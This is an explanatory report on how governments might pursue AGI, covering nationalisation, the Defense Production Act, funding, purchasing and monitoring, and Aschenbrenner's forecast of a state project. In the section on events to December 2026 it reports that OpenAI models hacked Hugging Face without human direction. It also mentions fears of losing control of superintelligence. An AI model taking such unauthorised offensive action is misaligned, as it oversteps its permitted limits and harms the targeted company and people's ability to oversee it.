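# Government pursuit of artificial general intelligence and the monitoring of AI researchers by intelligence agencies

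## What it means for a government to pursue AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. A government that takes the prospect seriously can try to build AGI, take control of a company that is trying to build it, fund research, buy companies' AI products, or monitor the people working on it. Observers often take any of these as a sign that a state is pursuing AGI, though these activities differ in who makes the decisions and in what they lead to. Most of the public documents are American because the United States publishes more than other governments do, which is no reason to treat it as the typical case.

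### The terms

"AGI" began as a researchers' label. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction (Wang, 2007; last updated February 2026), dates the field to a 2006 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and a workshop that about 40 people attended that year. These researchers wanted to distinguish general-purpose systems from the specialised programs that "AI" had come to mean, but they disagreed about what "general" should mean. Some took it to mean solving every problem that humans can solve, others every problem that a computer can solve in principle, and others only the potential to learn any kind of task given the right experience.

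The prevailing definition of AGI in Washington compares machines with humans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described AGI in its November 2024 annual report as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains". According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission added that such systems would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher, since a machine could equal a competent adult at everything and still not outdo a single leading mathematician. No agreed test exists to settle such cases, so Wang treats announcements that AGI has arrived as personal opinions. It would also be hard to disprove a government's claim that it has AGI, or its denial.

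Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields, but US government documents now use the term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the text. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* points out that the order keeps the definition of AI already in US law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, so it includes spam filters.

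A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. A thief who copies the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, but still lacks the knowledge to make the next one.

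Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication, used to train a model. Regulators have used it as a rough gauge of which models deserve attention. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take a machine performing a trillion operations a second about three million years. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the order, which Trump has since revoked, as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development.

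### Building, taking over, funding, buying and watching

A state AGI programme is a project aimed at AGI in which a government makes at least half of the main development and deployment decisions, whoever employs the staff. Those decisions include what to train, how large to make it, when to stop and who may use the result. The best-known example is still only a proposal, the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that the US-China commission made the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress in the same 2024 report. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways the US government could create a national project: nationalising developers, setting up its own project, or partnering with companies. The question of who decides matters most for partnerships, which count as state programmes if officials choose the training runs and control release, even when a company pays the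 engineers, but not if officials only provide land and electricity.

Nationalisation means that a government takes ownership or binding control of a private developer. A clear example from outside AI is the US railways, which the government took over running in December 1917 and handed back in 1920; the shareholders kept their shares throughout. No frontier AI developer is publicly known to have been nationalised. Trump has floated a milder step. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported in June that the president was open to partial public ownership of AI firms, and Trump later told *TIME* "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. His model was the chipmaker Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the common stock and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might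 Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A stake like that lets the government gain if the company prospers without giving it control over what the company builds.

Conversely, a state can have control without owning any shares. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a government project that uses so much of the available computing power that nobody else can carry out a frontier training run. The companies would remain private but lose their main business. A government could also take over a developer without pursuing AGI itself, for example to stop the developer's training or to run its existing models as a utility.

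When a government funds research, it leaves most decisions to the people who receive the money. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is a large current example. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) presents it as a way to speed up scientific discovery with AI. By July 2026, officials had announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a first selection of 278 projects, with more than 15 agencies contributing, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Officials quoted there talk about chronic disease, cancer and supply chains.

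The boundary with building AI is unclear here. BusinessWorld's *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data* quotes the Genesis plan to use federal datasets "to train scientific foundation models", which are large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks. So the US government does intend to build some AI through its national laboratories. But a model of proteins or materials is far from a system that does nearly all cognitive work. Counting Genesis as a state AGI programme would require evidence that its managers are aiming for general ability, which a budget figure, however large, cannot provide.

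Purchase is the most ordinary of the five. Suppose a spy agency pays a company for access to a chatbot, and its analysts use it to summarise intercepted messages. The agency can ask for changes, and may get them if it is a big enough customer. But the company decided what to train, and can sell much the same product to a bank. If anything, the contract is evidence that the agency has nothing better of its own, but only weak evidence, because an agency with a secret project would also have reasons to buy, such as comparing the product with its own.

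Monitoring means that a state systematically observes researchers, projects or their inputs, openly or secretly. This includes reading every paper from a foreign laboratory, and testing a company's model before release with the company's consent. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* reports that in an order of June 2026, Trump asked developers to share new models with the government voluntarily for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, is to develop a secret benchmark with two other government bodies. The NSA will then use the benchmark to judge whether a model counts as a frontier model.

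Intelligence services also distinguish collection, which gathers information on foreign people and projects, from counterintelligence, which tries to find and stop foreign spying on one's own. The June order is partly counterintelligence, since it commits the United States to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). A state can do a great deal of both without building any AI models. An agency can learn what others have achieved by reading papers and testing finished models, but to match them it would still need chips, engineers and a training run of its own, or a copy of the weights.

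Evidence about one of these activities can bear on another only if something further links them. A government that watches laboratories may be preparing to take them over, or it may be satisfied with watching, and its monitoring looks the same in both cases. Evidence about decisions would distinguish the two, such as legal powers over training runs, state officials who approve releases, or a data centre that the state has reserved for a general-purpose model.

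Official names are a poor guide to which government efforts are pursuing AGI, especially since the renaming order. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win, but the initiatives it lists include school programmes as well as the Genesis Mission. The "Super Intelligence Force" is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that it has a 120-day deadline and has told laboratories to report incidents. The Justice Department also has a "Super Intelligence Task Force", which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called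 the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Going by these descriptions, none of the three is building a model.

### How the question arose

In the early 2010s, the people who thought hardest about AGI were mostly outside government, and many of them assumed that a small group of researchers might build it first. Mitchell Porter's *A singularity scenario* (2012), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, suggested that a machine that would outgrow human control might instead emerge from a giant data centre the NSA was building at Bluffdale, Utah. *Wired* had just described the centre, which was meant to store and analyse the secret data the agency acquired, and had focused on the risk of domestic eavesdropping. Porter wrote his idea up as the outline of a novel in which a few devout Mormon computer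 scientists try to steer the facility's AI towards their own values. He thought it more realistic that a committee concerned with American national security would choose the AI's values.

After readers voted the post down without explaining why, Porter stated his claim plainly in a comment. He asked whether the NSA or the Singularity Institute was more likely to create the first AGI. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small non-profit that hoped to design an AI with benign goals. Porter thought it could "hardly be in doubt" that the NSA was more likely. The agency had a budget of billions and thousands of mathematicians with doctorates. Its mission required it to stay ahead of everyone in code-breaking and data analysis and therefore, he reasoned, in theoretical computer science. Because it worked in secret, work on AGI might already be much further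 along than nearly all his readers knew. He concluded that if the values of the first AGI would determine the future, what happened inside the NSA mattered far more than anything at the institute, and outsiders could at best hope that insiders would read what they wrote. One commenter called the conclusion almost inescapable but cautioned that the agency might be too slow.

As a comparison with a small charity, this was hard to fault in 2012, when many people saw AGI as a problem in mathematics and the NSA had the mathematicians. Porter paid much less attention to the comparison with larger rivals, which turned out to matter more. He named Google, IBM, Russia's security service and Japan's biggest supercomputer as conceivable rivals, but put the NSA well ahead of them all without giving a separate reason. He used secrecy to explain why nobody had seen an NSA project, which also meant that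 the lack of any visible project could not count against his claim. The one new fact in the post, the data centre, was evidence of surveillance. It showed that the agency could store and search intercepted messages, but not that it was trying to build a general intelligence.

Others besides Porter raised the subject. Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman had debated in 2011 when governments would take notice, Nick Bostrom discussed the monitoring of researchers by intelligence agencies in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and later writers surveyed who was working on AGI.

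### The position at the end of 2026

The most capable models publicly known come from companies, and as of early December 2026 no government has publicly confirmed a state AGI programme at the frontier. This is more certain for the United States, where the press follows the subject closely, than for states that publish little. On 3 December, members of the US administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed dates for controls that the companies will run themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if the cost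 of computing clusters and training runs grows to tens and hundreds of billions of dollars, only the largest technology companies, national governments or an American-led alliance project could pay it. The NSA's billions, which looked decisive compared with a charity's budget in 2012, would not be exceptional among such competitors.

Much current writing on the subject concerns what governments ought to do. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues that the state should take over AI developers because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is a separate question of what governments will do, on which there are three main views. The first is that governments will build AGI themselves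 or take control of whoever is about to build it. The second is that they will buy and steer AI but leave companies to develop it. The third is that intelligence agencies will play the main part by watching the leading researchers and copying what they make.

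## The view that governments will build AGI or take control of it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry. He nevertheless expects the US government to take charge of AGI. In Situational Awareness' *The Project*, an essay from June 2024, he offers this mainly as a prediction, whether or not anyone likes it. Other people reach the same conclusion from different starting points, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

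1. AGI would decide which states hold military and economic power.
2. States will come to believe this before AGI arrives, or as it arrives.
3. Private companies cannot keep AGI from foreign spies.
4. States have the money and the legal force to build AGI or take control of it.
5. Therefore they will.

### The case as its holders make it

Aschenbrenner accepts every step of this argument. He thinks that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI, that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He finds it absurd to think that a government would leave such a technology to a start-up. He also worries that a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The institutions that keep generals in check have a much longer track record than AI company boards.

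As evidence that officials will act, Aschenbrenner cites two occasions when the American government neglected a danger and then moved very fast. In late February 2020 few people in power took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. An American committee then ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to follow the same pattern, with scientists and officials gradually taking it more seriously and then moving faster after a frightening event, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself or proof that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories.

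In his timeline, the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027. A government project starts between late 2026 and 2028, and a few hundred leading researchers move to a secure site. AI systems that automate AI research set off an "intelligence explosion" in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

The US-China commission's November 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project-style AI initiative rests mostly on the claim about power. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission stressed partnerships with companies and proposed no specific investments.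 As an example of what a partnership might do, Helberg suggested speeding up permits for data centres. A programme that only sped up permits would leave companies in charge of what they trained.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI make the fullest case that companies cannot keep their secrets. They draw on 12 months of work and more than 100 interviews with special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and others. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them that colleagues joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab". Because US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can, the Harrises think Beijing may at times know more about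 OpenAI's progress than Washington does.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. The interviewees are mostly anonymous, Harris and Harris have blacked out many passages, and people who have spent their careers attacking secure facilities tend to find an ordinary company lax. The account of a data centre is more persuasive because the centre's head of security supplied one of the details. Former special forces operators who toured the building described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that would disable the $2 billion facility, and the head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months.

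Others who expect state control find it easy to predict that governments will want it. They think people have neglected the question of timing, since a government that acts late may find several companies in several countries close to AGI. They expect security officials to see the need for control before elected politicians do, and they expect control to start informally. For example, two officials might visit a laboratory and ask for regular updates, and mention the laws on exporting military technology only if the laboratory refused. They also expect governments that perceive a crisis to write whatever new laws they need.

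### Three routes to state control

A government could build AGI in its own classified programme. Before it could train anything, it would have to find the money, choose an agency, secure a site, obtain chips and electricity, and hire and vet researchers. Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies where such a project would belong, and settled on the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nuclear non-proliferation. They want funds that do not expire at the end of each year, and private background checks in place of slow official clearances. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could run the project day to day, because AI moves too quickly for the way the government hires and spends. Harris and Harris therefore favour a partnership in which officials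 supervise and companies supply the technical skill.

Aschenbrenner also expects companies to do much of the work, after a merger. He imagines a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud computing companies and the government, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). American competition law would normally discourage leading rivals from pooling their research, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 provides a way around it.

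Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes the procedure in Section 708 of the Act. The president initiates a voluntary agreement, and the sponsoring agency holds meetings, normally in public, to work out its terms. The attorney general consults the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and must then find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably do. Companies that keep to the agreement gain protection from antitrust claims. Trump has authorised the use of this procedure twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy. Section 708 protects cooperation but does not combine companies or oblige any to take part. No court has published a decision on how far the protection reaches.

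According to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that one acceptable outcome was a single collaborative laboratory that carried out all AI research, development and release. Altman is a likely partner in a national merger meant to keep the United States ahead, but he described a global body, which would defeat that purpose.

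The Defense Production Act allows the US president to require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before other orders. It also gives him some power over how suppliers distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks these powers, read literally, would let a government project crowd companies out of frontier training by taking the computing capacity they need. But she notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

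The Act does not let the president seize a company. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Outright nationalisation would therefore almost certainly need a new law, and the Fifth Amendment would oblige the government to compensate the owners.

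Presidents have still found many uses for the Defense Production Act. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reports that the Biden administration was using it to make AI companies report safety test results. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

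The legal basis for buying shares is weaker. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has never stated its authority for taking stakes in suppliers, and that the likely justifications fail. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the federal government has acquired or sought a stake, though 22 of the deals had only been announced. The Senate's bill would expressly authorise more share purchases until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

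### How a government project might be run

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States will or should centralise AGI development. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance to work out how such a project could avoid a catastrophe. Her main concern is alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, which nobody has solved for systems more capable than people.

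Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of new models and over what existing models may do. Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, each time computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

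Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. The president could also order a halt, but only through a designated person inside the project, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

At several checkpoints, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. These checkpoints would come before and after the main stage of training, before staff used the model in their own work, and before the model gained access to new systems. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes separate teams to audit the project and estimate its risks, and a division to track foreign projects and plan for crises such as the theft of model weights. The proposal also includes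 research on verifying a future treaty and limits on how much AI research the project may hand over to AI.

A company that pauses now may lose ground to a less careful competitor. She thinks a single national project could set one stopping rule without that fear. But she also thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary. A government that had taken over AGI to beat China would find pauses hard to accept. The board would most need Congress to back a pause when Congress was most afraid of losing the race.

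### Testing the argument

Governments act on what they believe, so the prediction depends less on whether AGI would actually decide the balance of power than on whether officials think it would. Many people in Washington already believe that AI is enormously important. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Trump has described it as potentially a bigger transformation than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, yet he concludes that regulation should not stifle it. For the prediction to hold, officials would have to believe more specifically that AGI is more like a nuclear weapon than a very large industry. Officials who believe that will want the government to control AGI, whereas those who compare AI with the internet will want American companies to build more of it.

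The threat of spies is also not enough to show that governments will take control of AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government assistance. But officials could vet staff, share intelligence and help guard data centres while the company keeps control of its research. Harris and Harris themselves say that the United States could take many of their recommended measures without a full national project.

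Government control would not remove the weaknesses in the supply chain. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and that an attacker could exploit. A government data centre would need the same equipment. Aschenbrenner would reply that good enough security requires constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed rooms and limits on their freedom to leave, all with close help from the intelligence agencies. That is a reason for the state to be deeply involved, but employees of private defence contractors already accept some of these restrictions.

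Funding is a greater obstacle to a government AGI project than proponents of this view suggest. In April 2025, Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for that year at $300 billion, almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. They doubted that the government could pay for the whole project, and suggested that it fund security, oversight and research on controlling AI while investors kept earning returns on the project's products. Aschenbrenner argues that Congress will find trillions of dollars once it is frightened, as it did in 2020. Harris and Harris partly agree, but think any warning dramatic enough to persuade Congress would probably come too late to start a secure project.

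Companies have meanwhile raised sums that once seemed to require government funding. Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, an investor newsletter, describes a planned campus in southern Ohio where OpenAI has committed to lease 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Earlier estimates suggested the campus could cost at least $500 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's leases there. The Department of Energy's role is to lease out the land, a former uranium enrichment site. A government that mainly wants AGI to be built in its own country has little reason to pay for what private investors are already financing.

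Even if every premise holds, a government might choose something less drastic than control, such as licensing, testing or a power to shut systems down. The argument therefore also needs the premise that none of these would be enough. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives a reason to believe it. He thinks that during an intelligence explosion the situation would change every week, and leaders would have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up. If progress becomes that fast, he is probably right that a licensing office could not cope. If the same progress takes a decade, officials will have time to try lesser measures, and the economist Alex Tabarrok's view that governments will buy AI instead of building it becomes more plausible. The Manhattan Project is one case among many technologies that states might have taken over, so it does not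 settle whether they would take control of AGI.

### Aschenbrenner's timetable and events to December 2026

The warning signs that Aschenbrenner predicted have appeared roughly when he expected. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. A bill in Congress and the administration's AI task force would both police AI developers rather than replace them. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, members of both parties cited the hack when they introduced the bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has concentrated on making companies report such incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as wanting candid dialogue with the companies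 without "holding people back from making these developments".

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a spy scandal that concerned chips rather than stolen AI models. After reports that American officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties called for investigations and tighter controls on chip exports.

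Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence is arriving and that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which would rule out a government project as well as a private one.

The Trump administration has been willing to coerce a frontier developer, but when Anthropic refused the military's terms, the government responded by ceasing to be its customer. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, recount that the company wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the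 Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of its models, then lifted them after 18 days. Anthropic sued, and one judgment permanently struck down an important designation, partly because it violated the Constitution. An appeals court left a second designation in place, so the Pentagon may still remove the company's products from its systems.

Other steps point in the same direction. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished federal framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. When the Justice Department announced its own task force in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said American innovators would continue to power development, Engadget reported.

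By early December 2026, the laboratories had not merged, and nobody had publicly reported that their leading researchers had moved to a secure site. Aschenbrenner's window for the project runs to 2028, so he may still be right. But his comparison with Covid suggested that a real shock would change policy within weeks. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, the US government has produced bills, task forces and reporting plans. He could reasonably answer that an attack on one company was too small a shock, but that makes his prediction harder to test until something worse happens.

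### Public ownership without a race

Some people want the state to take over AI companies for reasons that don't depend on competition with China. Ackerman (2026) wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* after readers mistook his first column for a call to bail out the companies. He argues that the owners should get nothing, and rejects the example of France, which made large payments when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the public or a few oligarchs should control a dangerous technology. He hopes that a resurgent American left will become comfortable with taking industries from their owners. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but the Act does not authorise confiscation, and seizure without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment.

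In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim describes a gentler precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for a dam on the Tennessee River and government factories, which the federal government had begun building during the First World War to make explosives. Congress rejected his bid, and the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority later took charge of the river's power. Kim reports that advocates now want the government to play a greater role in managing computing capacity, electricity and data, as well as models for national defence and code-breaking. Others propose giving citizens shares in AI profits, or giving governments "golden shares" that would let them veto decisions that threatened public safety. A golden share could give the state a great deal of control at little cost, though it would be more useful for stopping a project than for running one.

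These proposals have more political support than they would have had a few years ago, and not all of it comes from the left. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Trump's supporters for accepting federal stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, but Lau and colleagues describe promises of investigations and oversight and say the shape of any AI policy remains unclear. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a law to nationalise AI companies would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, which is more than the Democrats have in either.

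## The view that governments will buy and steer AI, and leave the building to companies

Governments buy most of what they need, including most of what their armed forces need, and on this view they will do the same with AI. They will pay companies for access to models and try to influence the industry through contract terms, research grants, testing and export rules, while companies continue to decide what to train. This view is compatible with believing that AGI is coming soon and will decide wars.

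### AI as an industrial input

Maxwell Tabarrok made this case in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), a reply to Aschenbrenner. He accepts that investment in AI will grow a hundredfold, that this will be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he compares AI to electricity, which spread quickly, made the people who had it far more powerful than those who did not, and is essential to every tank and missile and the factories that make them. Private inventors and companies developed electricity without a Manhattan Project, and private companies still generate most of it. Tabarrok says the same of explosives, steel, computing and the internet. Governments need all of these to fight and to keep order, but they remain customers, and often not the largest. His history fits the United States better than France or China, where state-owned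 companies generate most of the electricity.

Tabarrok argues that a state can keep a weapon secret without owning everything that goes into it. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with plenty of both cannot build one without the blueprints and the engineers. The government can therefore guard the last few steps of production and leave the earlier ones open. He regards nuclear weapons as an outlier because the state directly oversees an unusually large share of both their supply chain and the demand for them.

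Whether AI is more like the bomb or the power station depends on how much work remains after a company has trained a model. Engineers usually add scaffolding, software that gives the model tools and leads it through a task step by step. Tabarrok borrows an example from Aschenbrenner himself, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-Bench, a test made from real programming problems, on its own and 14% to 23% with the scaffolding of a coding assistant called Devin. Devin's makers had a product to sell without owning the model. An army could likewise buy access to a commercial model and add its own software, war plans and intercepted messages, which it already knows how to keep secret. The models in this example are long out of date, so the figures illustrate the argument but don't show how much scaffolding matters now.

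One weakness in the comparison with the bomber is that a small team can write good scaffolding in a few months. A rival would struggle to copy the training run, but could skip it by stealing the weights. So the weights may be the secret most worth guarding, and they sit in the part of the supply chain that Tabarrok would leave open. Even if the company stayed private, the state would have to be far more involved in it than in a power station. Tabarrok also concedes that if AGI were a single system that could complete any task on command, governments would fight hard to lock everyone else out. A model that wrote its own scaffolding and planned the operation would come close to that.

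### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

American officials often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, examines where the comparison helps and where it misleads. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of armed conflict, while company heads answer to investors. A released model also does its damage later and less directly than a nuclear weapon, when other people misuse it.

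Gibbons finds a bigger difference in surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. States can do this because they hold the weapons themselves. AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as they can, and Gibbons questions whether anyone could protect such models to the same standard.

She only partly agrees with those who expect governments to buy AI. In her War on the Rocks article, she rejects relying on corporate goodwill as a policy. She wants rules that bind every developer, and suggests that the public may have to wait longer for the most capable models. She also says that if AI threatens humanity's existence, it should have the same surety as nuclear weapons. Readers who are sure that it does could take this as an argument for state custody.

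In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder makes that argument more bluntly. He writes that countries do not let private companies build or sell nuclear weapons, so they should not leave a comparably dangerous technology almost unregulated. But he also mentions civilian nuclear technology, which develops under elaborate international rules. In the United States, private companies own nuclear power stations under government licence. Controlling AI like nuclear technology could therefore mean licensing the companies that build it instead of replacing them.

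AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also argues that the military value of AI is a matter of degree. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. If the paper is right about AI, a government that buys the second-best model loses only a little and can sign a better contract next year. Aschenbrenner would disagree, because he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

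Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started the atomic bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. With AI, companies already have the laboratories and the experts, so a state that wants to lead must catch up with them or take them over. The historian Adam Tooze, in a column for the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan, traces this to a shift in research budgets from the public to the private sector after the Cold War. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash and now rely increasingly on Wall Street. State direction and private profit also went together in the nuclear arms race, the standard example of a government project. Tooze notes that private contractors received much of the roughly $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on it up to 1996.

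### Why buying costs less than building

A company pays the large cost of developing a frontier model once, and serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, a company with millions of customers can spread that cost among them, so a ministry that buys access pays only a small share. A ministry that trained an equally good model for itself would pay the full $1 billion, and would soon have to pay again as better models appeared.

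A government that buys AI can also switch models much more easily than one that has built its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month, and maybe every week. He therefore wants several suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

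Government and company spending are hard to compare exactly, but companies spend far more. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the Pentagon signed contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. At most, the four contracts would cost $800 million, less than 0.3% of the $300 billion that Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to invest that year.

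WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) puts the Pentagon's total budget request for 2026 at $961.6 billion. Of that, $33.7 billion was for science, technology and autonomous systems, about a ninth of what the cloud companies expected to spend a year earlier. None of these figures covers frontier AI alone, because cloud companies also build for ordinary customers and the Pentagon's science money also pays for much more than computing.

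The United States could still afford to build AGI, since the Pentagon's request alone was three times the cloud companies' figure, but no agency has that much money free. An agency would have to persuade Congress to borrow the money or take it from something else, while a company has to persuade only its investors.

Even a well-funded government project would have trouble hiring researchers and getting enough chips. Ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay their leading researchers many times that. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* treats chips as a tighter limit on a national project than electricity. Developers are already building large data centres at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. Expanding both to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's.

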